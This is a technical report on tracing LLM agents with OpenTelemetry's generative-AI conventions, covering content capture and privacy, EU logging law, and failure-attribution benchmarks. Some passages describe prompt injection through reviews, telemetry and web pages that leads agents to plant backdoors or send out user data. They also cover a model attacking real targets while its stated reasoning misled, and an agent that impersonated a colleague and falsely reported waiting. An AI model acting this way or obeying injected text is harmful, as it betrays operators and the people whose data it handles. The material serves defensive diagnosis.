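After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, developers needed to record model calls, but no standard existed for doing so. By early 2024, the instrumentation projects OpenLLMetry, OpenInference and Langtrace had each invented their own names for the data they recorded, as Groves recounts. OpenTelemetry formed a working group for generative AI in April 2024 and added its first text on language models on 16 April.

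Groves notes that the early versions 1.27 and 1.28, from mid-2024, did not cover tools, agents, document retrieval or evaluation. In early 2025, none of the large instrumentation libraries had fully adopted the conventions.

Version 1.37, in mid-2025, changed how instrumentation records messages. Until then, every message had been a separate event. The refund run shows why this became a problem, since the harness resends the whole conversation each time:

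- First call: the prompt, the customer's message and the model's reply make three events.
- Second call: the model's first reply and the lookup result are now part of the input, so there are five.
- Third call: the second reply and the refund result bring it to seven.

The run would produce 15 events. In general, n calls of this kind produce n(n + 2) events, so a run with 20 model calls would produce 440. Version 1.37 instead put the prompt, the input messages and the output messages in three attributes, either on the span or in a single event for each call. The 20-call run then needs at most 20 events. The run still stores as much text, but an engineer no longer has to piece each request together from separate events.

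The same version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Greptime lists the main changes in this and later releases:

| Version | Main changes for generative AI |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New message format; new attribute for the provider |
| 1.38 | Evaluation-result event; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
| 1.39 | MCP conventions |
| 1.40 | Document retrieval; cached tokens; guidance on counting Anthropic's tokens |
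| 1.41 | Workflows; reasoning tokens; metrics for streamed answers; tool name required in the span's name |

OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for these conventions on 5 May 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule. The new repository had 123 open issues by 22 May (OpenTelemetry, 2026), though the project may have carried many of them over from the old one. OpenTelemetry then moved the definitions out of the core conventions in version 1.42, in June. Wang explains that the core repository now marks the old definitions as deprecated because they moved, not because OpenTelemetry is abandoning the names.

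### Status in December 2026

The conventions are still in Development. OpenTelemetry gave that status to its pages on model calls, agents, metrics and events (*Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*) before moving the conventions to a new repository, where its notice *Moved* now directs readers. In June, the new repository had no releases, and its page had "TODO" in place of the schema URL, an address that telemetry can carry to show which version it follows. Wang found that there was still no official release on 21 August. In October, Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, described the conventions as not yet stable. In late November, OpenTelemetry's registry listed every current `gen_ai` attribute as moved and none as stable.

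Several secondary pages report that some or all of the conventions are stable, but they disagree about when this happened. amtocsoft's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) dates stability to version 1.27, which came out in 2024. CallSphere's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions for AI Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the conventions for model calls left the experimental stage in early 2026, and Business Tech Navigator reports a stable release from the new repository in June. OpenTelemetry's own text from April 2026 contradicts the first two claims, and the state of the repository in August contradicts the third.

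Because of this status, OpenTelemetry tells libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions to keep sending the old format by default. Users can switch to the new format by setting `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`, which also turns off the old one. A team that changes this setting without updating its dashboards can therefore cause the silent zeros itself. The setting selects the latest version that each library supports, so two libraries with the same setting may still send different names.

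### What libraries really send

In May 2026, Groves compared the output of more than a dozen libraries and products with the conventions. He put Pydantic AI, AWS Strands and Microsoft Agent Framework, which all produce OpenTelemetry data without an added library, in his top tier, and found various faults in others.

| Fault | Example from Groves | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right names, wrong types | Spring AI sends every value as text | The storage system must convert token counts before adding them |
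| Standard attributes converted away | Adapters for OpenInference and Langfuse replace `gen_ai` names with their own | Only tools that know those names can read the data |
| Old and new names together | LiteLLM sends both `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name` | Queries for either name work, but spans are larger |
| New names without the new structure | OpenLLMetry adds the message attributes but not their standard format | Viewers may fail to display the conversation |
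| Wrong values | OpenLIT records `xai` instead of `x_ai` | A search for the provider misses these calls |
| Missing spans | OpenLIT puts tool calls in attributes of the parent span | The trace has no separate duration for each tool |

Wrong types can be hard to notice because the values look correct on screen. If a storage system compares token counts as text, "90" comes after "1500", since 9 is greater than 1. A list of the most expensive calls would then put a cheap one near the top.

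The value `xai` is probably left over from the older conventions. It was correct for `gen_ai.system`, but OpenTelemetry changed the spelling to `x_ai` when it introduced `gen_ai.provider.name`. A developer who renamed the attribute without updating its value would have made this error.

Groves's rankings need some caution. He jokingly calls them "My Personal Totally Objective Tier List", and two of the products in the lowest tier, Langfuse and Arize AI's OpenInference, come from competitors of Datadog. His specific findings are more useful than the ranks because anyone can check them against the raw spans. Some of these findings may already be out of date, because Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an option that writes the `gen_ai` names alongside OpenInference's own.

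His slides also show how easy these mistakes are to make. They use `gen_ai.usage.total_tokens` as an example of a correct attribute, but OpenTelemetry's registry has no attribute with that name, only separate ones for input and output tokens.

Many companies write their own instrumentation, and Groves found that its quality ranges from perfect to "wildly off". An AI module for the website software Drupal had sent its token counts packed into a single list named `token_usage`. Drupal's *[Layer 2] Align ai_observability OTel emission to GenAI semantic conventions (gen_ai.\*)*|A proposal by Drupal's developers would add the standard attributes and keep the old ones until a later major version. This would give users time to change their dashboards, but any query that added the old and new counts together would count tokens twice.

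### Checking with Weaver

OpenTelemetry Weaver reads machine-readable conventions. OpenTelemetry uses it to manage the new repository's dependency on the core conventions. Weaver's `registry live-check` command compares real telemetry with the official list of attributes.

Arize AI uses Weaver to test OpenInference. A script runs the library against mock provider APIs, sends the resulting traces to Weaver, and prints which standard attributes appeared and which were missing. The mock APIs always return the same answers, so any difference between two tests comes from the library or the conventions, not the model.

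The shop can also use Weaver for its own names. skills.sh's *OpenTelemetry Weaver* explains that an organisation can define conventions on top of OpenTelemetry's and generate code from them. If the shop defines `shop.order.id` once, all its teams can use the generated name instead of typing slightly different versions.

This kind of check verifies the form of the data but not whether the values are correct. A library that records 200 input tokens instead of 1,700 would still pass, because it sends a whole number under the right name. The wrong refund could also pass, since `shop.order.id` would contain a valid order number.

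OpenTelemetry is now testing whether agents can write the instrumentation. *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, November 2026) describes an experiment in which a team of agents inspects a framework, proposes a plan, writes the code and uses Weaver to check the telemetry that the code produces. Engineers review the plan and the finished code. The experiment is meant to save the time engineers now spend finding where to add instrumentation in each framework's code and updating it as the framework changes.

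Weaver suits this work because it gives the agents an objective test to meet. Groves warns that language models tend to copy the most common examples, and most existing instrumentation predates version 1.37. An agent working from memory would probably use outdated names, which Weaver can detect. Weaver is less able to detect a span that opens in the wrong place, such as one that starts after the model has begun to answer and so records too short a duration. The engineers have to catch such errors in review.

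### Adoption by model providers

By May 2026, several coding assistants could export OpenTelemetry data. OpenTelemetry reports that VS Code Copilot sent traces, metrics and events, while OpenAI's Codex sent metrics and structured logs. Anthropic's Claude Code sent metrics and logs, with traces in beta.

In October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that the public beta covers the Messages API, which programs use to call the model, Claude Managed Agents, and Anthropic's software kits. Export is especially useful for agents that run on a provider's servers, because customers can't add instrumentation there.

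A product can support OpenTelemetry without using the standard names. Wang distinguishes transport, which moves telemetry between systems, from semantics, which give the fields a shared meaning. Claude Code's span names, for example, start with `claude_code.`, so a search for spans called `invoke_agent` or `chat` would miss them. Customers who combine a provider's traces with their own should first compare a few raw spans from each.

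Tools that receive the data have also adopted the conventions. Datadog translates the `gen_ai` attributes for models, tokens and operations into its own format, so customers can send standard spans without converting them.

### Adopting now or waiting

The main argument for adopting the conventions now is that they make it easier to change tools. In a post titled *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, the developer Gabriel Anhaia points out that the database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January 2026 and that Cisco announced plans to buy Galileo, another observability vendor, in April. A company whose instrumentation uses a vendor's private names may have to rewrite it if the new owner changes the product. With standard names, the company can keep much of its instrumentation. Switching still takes work, because saved queries, custom attributes and support for the conventions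 differ between tools.

An agent's trace stays connected even if one layer uses the wrong names, because the identifiers that join spans into a tree don't depend on the `gen_ai` names. Groves's claim that such a layer "breaks the whole chain" is therefore too strong. The layer would, however, appear without a useful label, and its tokens would be missing from the totals. These gaps matter most for companies whose agents use several frameworks.

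The main reason to wait before adopting the conventions for generative AI is that they change often. Every release from 1.37 to 1.41 altered them, and OpenTelemetry has given no date for a stable version. The conventions also tend to lag behind agent designs, so a team with an unusual design may find that they have no name for its most important step. Workflows were added only in version 1.41, and Wang describes operations for planning and memory in the newer repository. Fngi expects further work on how several agents cooperate.

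For a new agent, adopting the current conventions now is better than waiting for a stable release. The agent needs some set of names from its first day, and a team that invents its own will probably have to replace all of them later. A team that adopts the conventions will have to replace only the names that change, and the basic ones for models and tokens have been fairly settled since version 1.37. An established team with one framework, one observability tool and working dashboards has less to gain and can reasonably wait.

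Fngi recommends treating the names as a versioned contract, translating them in one place before export, and regularly checking that dashboards still cover all the data. To check coverage, the shop could track the share of model-call spans that have a token count. A sudden drop in that share would reveal a changed name before anyone mistook the missing tokens for savings.

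## Recording prompts and tool data: privacy, security and legal duties

Without content capture, the shop's trace lists the agent's steps but not the text needed to explain the wrong refund. Capturing that text may also record the customer's address, confidential refund rules from the prompt, or a password that a tool returned by mistake. Nobody knows in advance which run will go wrong, so the shop has to decide whether to keep such text for all 200,000 runs a day. Strict limits on access can slow an investigation, as privacy rules did when Anthropic was looking for the faults in its Claude models in 2025.

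### Three ways to handle the text

OpenTelemetry's conventions describe three ways to handle a model's instructions, inputs and outputs. By default, instrumentation doesn't record them. The second option is to record them as attributes on the span, which OpenTelemetry considers best for test environments and for stores that comply with privacy law. The third is to save them in a separate system and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends in production when the text is sensitive or large.

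| | No content | Content on the span | Content stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored per day | None | About 3.7 GB | About 3.7 GB, or 1.4 GB without repeated messages |
| Who can read it | Nobody | Everyone with access to the traces | Only people with access to the second store |
| Retention | No text to delete | Text normally lasts as long as the trace | Text can expire before the trace |
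| Use in explaining the wrong refund | Shows the steps but not the mistake | Shows the complaint beside the refund | Shows the same, if the engineer has permission and the text still exists |

The sizes assume four bytes per token. The refund run's three model calls contain 4,620 tokens of input and output, or about 18 KB. Much of this is repetition, because the last call alone contains the whole conversation, at 1,790 tokens. To avoid storing the repeats, the shop would have to write upload code that recognises them.

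A few gigabytes a day is manageable, but individual texts can be too long. By default, Anthropic's add-in for Microsoft Office cuts each prompt, tool input and tool output at 4,000 characters, according to *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*. Anthropic warns customers who raise the limit that many storage systems shorten or drop oversized values, and that a dropped span disappears from the audit trail. If the shop applied the same limit to a long list of orders, the cut might fall just before the lamp. An engineer would then see only the kettle and might try to repair the order database, although the agent had seen both orders. Recording each output's full length, as the add-in does, would reveal the cut.

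Some libraries can already store prompts and answers outside the trace. OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation* describes a Python library that can upload them to cloud storage and record their addresses on the span. But the conventions don't yet define a common way to record these addresses, so another vendor's trace viewer may not be able to open the stored content.

The OpenTelemetry conventions recommend that instrumentation run the upload code even when sampling drops the trace. A shop that kept 1% of its traces could therefore store the text of all 200,000 daily runs, 198,000 of them without a trace, unless its upload code applied the same sampling rule.

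The best choice for the shop is probably to store the text separately, keep it for a short time, and record the order number as an attribute on the refund span. An engineer could then find the affected runs after the text had expired, but could not learn why the agent chose the kettle.

### What tools record by default

OpenTelemetry's Python library for OpenAI's client records no content by default, as the conventions advise. The OpenTelemetry package that manages these settings lets users put the text on spans, in events or in both. Claude Code also requires separate settings to include prompts, tool details and tool content, even when tracing is on.

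Other products record the text unless the user turns this off. Traceloop's *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* says the package writes prompts and completions to spans by default to make debugging easier. OpenAI's 2025 code on GitHub shows that its agent toolkit also included sensitive data by default. Sentry's *Data Privacy* says the monitoring company's agent integrations send prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results by default. Earlier versions of Sentry's software left this content out unless the user asked for it, so a routine upgrade could start sending customers' messages to another company.

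Telemetry defaults can differ even between products from the same supplier. Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, notes that Claude Cowork's telemetry includes full details by default, whereas Claude Code's leaves out prompts and tool arguments.

Even a detailed record may have gaps. The record from Anthropic's Office add-in includes the user's prompt, the tools' inputs and outputs, and the address of the open document, but not the text of the assistant's replies. An auditor could therefore see how the agent changed a spreadsheet, but not how it described the change to the user. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* nevertheless calls the record a complete transcript.

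The shop can check its setup by sending a test message with an unusual invented name, then searching for that name in every system that receives telemetry.

### Removing sensitive text

Redaction is safest inside the agent's own process, because the sensitive text then never leaves it. OpenTelemetry's upload code can alter messages before the instrumentation records them, so one function can clean both the separate copy and the span. That function receives only the instructions, inputs and outputs of model calls, so the shop would have to clean the arguments and results on tool spans separately.

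Redaction at the Collector lets the shop apply one set of rules to many programs, including those whose code it can't change. But the original text crosses the network before it is redacted, and the rules don't cover programs that send their telemetry elsewhere. If the shop redacts after the Collector has copied the data for different systems, and cleans only the copy for troubleshooting, its evaluation tool still receives the original.

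Most automatic redaction works by matching patterns in text. In AI content, Sentry's standard rules replace email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a common type of access key). Sentry keeps this list short so that conversations remain readable. It applies the rules only after the text has reached its servers.

Suppose the customer gives her name and street, mentions that the flickering lamp triggered her son's epilepsy, and adds the code for her front door. None of this matches Sentry's patterns. The mention of epilepsy also falls under the stricter conditions that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets for health data.

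Patterns can also remove too much. If the shop's order numbers had 16 digits, about one in ten would pass the standard check for a valid card number. A rule that relied on length and that check would delete those order numbers, along with the evidence of a wrong refund.

A language model can recognise names and medical details that patterns miss, but it can also overlook some, and it requires another model call. For known fields, a better method is pseudonymisation, which replaces each value with a code that is always the same for that value. An engineer could then see that the agent refunded a different order from the one in the complaint, without learning either order number. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data, because the shop can use its key to link the codes back to the customer.

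### Deleting one customer's data

The GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. To honour a customer's request, the shop has to find every copy of the customer's text. Copies may be in the trace store, the evaluation tool, the separate content store, backups, test sets and an engineer's bug report. A customer identifier on every trace makes the search much easier, although it also makes the traces more clearly personal data. The identifier won't help if the request comes from someone else mentioned in the text, such as a friend whose address the customer gave for a delivery.

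Storing the text separately from the traces makes deletion simpler, because once the shop deletes the text, the references in all the copied traces no longer retrieve anything. For backups, the shop can encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and destroy that key on request. Neither method removes text that someone has already pasted into a bug report.

The supplier's software also has to support deletion. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data*, a developer complained that they could not select and delete traces that had recorded sensitive data by mistake. One user's undated post is weak evidence about OpenAI's current product, but a company should test deletion before it turns on content capture. Automatic expiry is the most reliable safeguard because it doesn't depend on finding each customer's data. If every store deletes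 the text after 30 days, a forgotten copy does limited harm.

### Summaries instead of transcripts

A company that wants to know how people use its agent may not need to read individual conversations. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by describing the user's request, and leaves out personal details.
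2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without personal details.
4. Clio removes groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. A model arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has used it to study a million real conversations and to find coordinated misuse that looked harmless when each conversation was viewed on its own, such as a network of accounts producing spam.

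Clio's protections reduce the chance of exposing someone but give no mathematical guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from Google researchers that uses differential privacy. This technique adds controlled randomness so that including or leaving out any single conversation changes the likely results very little. The randomness makes it harder to report accurately on small groups.

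OpenAI promises some customers that it will not keep their prompts and answers. Its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction alone, but *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that some serious risks appear only across several interactions. OpenAI has previewed a way to look for such risks while keeping its promise.

These summaries wouldn't explain the refund error. Clio would probably describe the conversation as a request to refund a damaged lamp, just as it would if the agent had refunded the right order. It could reveal a growing group of customers complaining about wrong refunds, but only if they noticed the mistake and enough of them wrote back. Summaries are a good way to decide what to investigate, and they can justify keeping transcripts for a shorter time, but an engineer would still need the text of at least one run to find the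 cause of the error.

### Trace stores as targets

A trace store with content capture collects text from many customers and tools in one place, so it can be more valuable to a thief than any single tool. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet without a password, so anyone who found the address could query the data. The database had a column of span names and over a million log entries, some with chat history and access keys in plain text. Wiz describes the discovery in *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information, Including Chat History* (2025) and reports that DeepSeek closed the database after learning of it.

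An attacker may also try to redirect telemetry before it reaches the store. For instance, a code repository could include settings that turn on content capture and send a developer's prompts to the attacker's server. Claude Code ignores such settings from a repository, although a repository can still turn telemetry off. Organisations can also fix the destination for all their developers, but according to Anthropic, until version 2.1.251 a developer's own setting could still send some detailed traces elsewhere.

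Credentials for sending telemetry also need protection. The Office add-in exports traces from each user's browser, so any access key in its settings reaches every signed-in user. Anthropic recommends sending the traces to a Collector that the customer runs, which can hold the storage system's key instead.

Hostile text in a trace can also do harm long after the agent's run has ended. An attacker could put instructions in a product review that the refund agent reads through a tool. Even if the agent ignored them, the trace would preserve them for a person or a model to read later. A trace viewer that displayed the text as a web page might load an image from the attacker's server and reveal who was reading, or show an engineer a convincing false link. Trace viewers should therefore display recorded content as plain text.

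*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on agents that read telemetry to diagnose and repair computer systems. Without access to the telemetry store, an attacker could send requests that caused errors and so place chosen text in the logs, which misled the agent into harmful actions. The researchers' defence removes untrusted text from telemetry before the agent reads it. This works for ordinary logs because diagnosis seldom requires outsiders' text, but it suits agent traces poorly. For example, a model checking a refund has to read the customer's message, which could include a false note that a manager had already approved the payment.

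The shop can limit the damage by making sure the model that analyses traces has no tools that change anything and no access to other customers' data. It should also compare the model's conclusion with the payment record, which the customer can't write to.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment and AI safety components in regulated products. A shop's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the shop, although the GDPR would. They would apply to a company that sells an agent for screening job applicants (the "provider" under the Act) and to the employers that use it (the "deployers"). An employer that built the agent for its own use would be both.

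| Article | Duty | Who it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system in use and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Provider |

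Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logging for three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, as the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly applies the biometric list to all high-risk systems.

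**When the duties apply.** *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act without changing their wording. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The amendment doesn't postpone Article 72, but that article has little practical effect yet because it requires providers to monitor compliance with rules that don't apply yet.

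A system in use before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for existing systems may be hard to apply to agents, whose prompts, tools and models can all change within a month. The amendment contains no test for when several small changes add up to a significant one.

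The amendment also allows the EU's AI Office to order some companies to retain data the office needs to check compliance. This power mainly concerns providers that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Those companies need a way to exempt data covered by such an order from automatic deletion.

A trace with default settings would probably not satisfy the duties. It normally includes the model's name, the tool calls and any errors, which would help a provider notice that its supplier had replaced the model. But without content capture or added attributes, it wouldn't show that the recruitment agent had rejected an applicant because it misread her qualifications. If the provider kept only 1% of traces, it might also discard the runs that revealed the risk. Deleting traces after 30 days would fall short of the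 six-month minimum.

A provider could build a suitable log from the same instrumentation. For every run, the log would record the versions of the model and prompt, an identifier for the application, the decision, the reason category and any change by a human reviewer. The provider would keep these records for at least six months and check for lost spans. Even then, it couldn't yet be sure of complying. According to the amendment, the duties were postponed partly because technical standards were late. The European Commission also still has to issue guidance on the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. That guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply.

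The GDPR requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than needed. Article 19 of the AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which seems to conflict with this, but it makes an exception where other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 12 requires a record of events, not full transcripts. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, concludes from the two laws that organisations should log only what Article 12's purposes require and pseudonymise where possible.

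That reading is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long to keep the underlying text. Suppose the provider keeps decisions for six months and the text for 30 days. If a rejected applicant complains after three months, the log will contain the decision and its stated reason but not the answers that the agent misread. Keeping all the text for six months would solve this but would reduce every other applicant's privacy. The provider could instead keep only the text of rejected applications longer, under stricter access controls, and delete the rest early. It would have to justify the longer period by showing that people do complain that late and that the text helps resolve their complaints.

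## What traces leave out and how well they reveal the cause of a failure

An engineer investigating the wrong refund may want to know what the agent did, what effects followed and why the agent chose the kettle. Even if the shop keeps every span and all the text, a trace from the agent's own software shows what the agent did best. It shows effects only as the tools reported them, and reasons only as far as the model wrote them down.

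### What the agent did

With content capture on, the refund trace shows which tools the agent called, in what order and with which arguments. The engineer can treat this as fact if no spans are missing and the trace didn't break in two. Even then, two gaps remain.

The first is the text that the model actually received. A harness may shorten a tool's result before passing it on. If it cut the lamp from a long list of orders, the tool's span would contain both orders, but the model would have received only the kettle order. An engineer reading only that span would blame the model for the harness's mistake. Many research logs have this gap because they keep only each step's output. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes TraceElephant, a newer collection of failed runs that also includes the context the agent received at every step.

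A harness can also write text that looks like an agent's. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator agent directs several others. In 26 of them (45%), the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human labellers had blamed most of these failures on one of the other agents. A separate span for the harness's final step would have made the crash easy to notice.

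### What effects followed

The refund span records that the payment service returned a success code after 0.6 seconds, but not where the money went. The payment service's records show that. For a tool with one narrow job, the shop can find what the span leaves out by comparing it with those records.

Traces leave out much more when an agent runs commands on a computer. A coding agent's trace may contain a single span called "run script", with the script's output and a success code. The script may have started a dozen other programs that read files, changed them or contacted other machines, and those programs create no spans unless someone has instrumented them. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and adds a backdoor to the code it is meant to tidy up. The application's trace shows a successful tool call and the operating system's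 log shows a process writing to a file, but neither record alone reveals the attack.

AgentSight records both sides from outside the agent. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program has to go through it to open a file, start another program or use the network. AgentSight works in five steps:

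1. Probes on the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic copy the text going to and from the model while it is readable. AgentSight reassembles answers that arrive in pieces.
2. Other probes record system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection.
3. A filter inside the kernel keeps only events from the agent and the programs descended from it.
4. AgentSight matches the model's replies to system events in three ways. It checks whether the program descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and whether a filename, address or command in the reply reappears in the event.
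5. A second language model, prompted to act as a security analyst, reads the combined record and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Zheng and colleagues measured the cost on three tasks with Claude Code.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
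| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The advertised figure of under 3% holds for the average, which is 2.9%, but not for two of the three tasks. Each task ran only three times per setting, and because an agent's speed varies from run to run, that is too few to measure differences of this size precisely.

In the first of three case studies, a project's instructions sent a coding agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read a file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. In the second case, AgentSight identified an agent that kept repeating the same failing web search. In the third, it followed six coding agents and found that they delayed each other by locking shared files.

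These cases show that the method can work, but not how often it misses an attack or raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require testing it on many normal and hostile runs. Zheng and colleagues overstate the matching when they say it definitively establishes causes, because an event that follows a reply by 200 milliseconds may be unrelated to it. The filter may also discard work that the agent hands to a program that is already running, such as a job scheduler, because that work doesn't descend from the agent's process. AgentSight copies the model's traffic whether or not the agent's developers have turned on content capture, so it carries the same privacy risks.

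Kernel-level recording would add little for the refund agent, because the payment happens on another company's computers, where the shop can't place probes. Such recording is much more useful for coding agents and others that can run arbitrary commands on the operator's own machines.

The underlying technique is becoming a standard tool. On 30 October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation, OBI. It captures metrics and traces from running Linux applications without changes to their source code, starting with request rates, errors, response times and the connections between services. OBI can fill in missing spans around an agent, such as those from an old order service that nobody has instrumented. Linking those spans to what the model intended takes a separate step, such as AgentSight's matching.

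### Why the agent did it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that text could show why the agent chose the kettle, but the shop may not have access to it. Some providers return only a summary, which could omit the sentence that explains the choice, and others withhold the reasoning and report only the number of tokens it used.

Even complete reasoning is only text that the model generated, and it may not describe what determined the action. Suppose the model wrote that the customer probably meant her most recent order. That may be why it picked the kettle, or it may have picked the kettle because it came first in the list and then produced a plausible reason.

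The AISI incident in July 2026 shows that an agent's written reasoning can differ from the cause of its actions. Claude Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated, which seemed to explain the attack. But in replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, evidence that the targets were real didn't stop the model, so the stated belief was not what kept the attack going. This was one model in an unusual hacking exercise, so it doesn't show how often written reasoning misleads in ordinary runs. It does suggest testing such reasoning by changing a fact it relies on and seeing whether the action changes too.

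Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that tools for translating this activity into text now underlie monitors the company runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Finding the step at fault

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step at fault in a failed run. The usual target is the decisive error, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The responsible agent is the one that took that step.

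The decisive error can come well before anything looks wrong. In one run that Deng and colleagues examine, several agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another misread it, leaving out the film in tenth place and including the one just below. At step 19, the system gave the answer as five instead of six. Only this final answer looks wrong, but correcting step 16 would have fixed it.

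Wang and colleagues measured the delay between the original fault and the visible failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The percentages are approximate because Claude annotated the runs, using a separate instance for each, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. The general pattern is plausible, since later steps build on earlier ones.

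One of their examples shows how few of an agent's steps may matter. An agent was told to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the 201 events in the log, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. An engineer who started from the end would have to read back through dozens of identical waiting steps.

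If the lookup in the refund run returned both orders, the decisive error is the second model call. If the database omitted the lamp, it is less clear which error to call decisive. The agent used the information it had, although it could have noticed that a kettle doesn't match a complaint about a lamp. Either repairing the database or adding a check to the agent would have prevented the wrong refund.

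Many real failures have more than one plausible cause. *AgentRx* (2026) reports that 68% of the Magentic-One runs it analysed contained at least two failures. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably name different causes for the same failure, and that much of language models' apparent weakness at identifying causes came from benchmarks that accepted only one.

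### The first benchmarks

The Who&When dataset, from 2025, contains 184 failed runs on research and web tasks, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from Magentic-One. Human labellers marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. Of the first methods tested on the dataset, the best at identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of runs, but none identified the exact step in more than 14.2%.

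MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives its size as 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. MAST provides a shared vocabulary for counting problems, but a label such as "incorrect verification" doesn't identify the step to change. Automated labels can also vary with the judge model. In tests reported in *MAESTRO* (2026), judge models disagreed about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer and definitions.

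*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark closest to what a company would have. It contains 148 traces in an OpenTelemetry format, with 1,987 spans and 841 errors marked by annotators with software engineering experience. The traces come from a team of agents answering research questions and a single agent repairing software. Deshpande and colleagues gave the coding agent awkward instructions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors. A method has to find both the location and the category of each error, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

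### Results in 2026

Since then, methods that break a run into parts have done far better than those that ask a model to read the whole run at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) judged each TRAIL span separately, then looked for wider problems, such as repeated tool calls, across each agent's spans. For Who&When, Deng and colleagues mapped how each step used information from earlier ones. They then traced suspicious steps through this map to their sources and effects, and asked a model to choose the decisive error.

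| Benchmark and measure | Best result in the benchmark's original paper (2025) | 2026 model reading the run in one pass | Same 2026 model with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, responsible agent | 53.5% | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Who&When, exact step | 14.2% | 17.9% | 52.7% |
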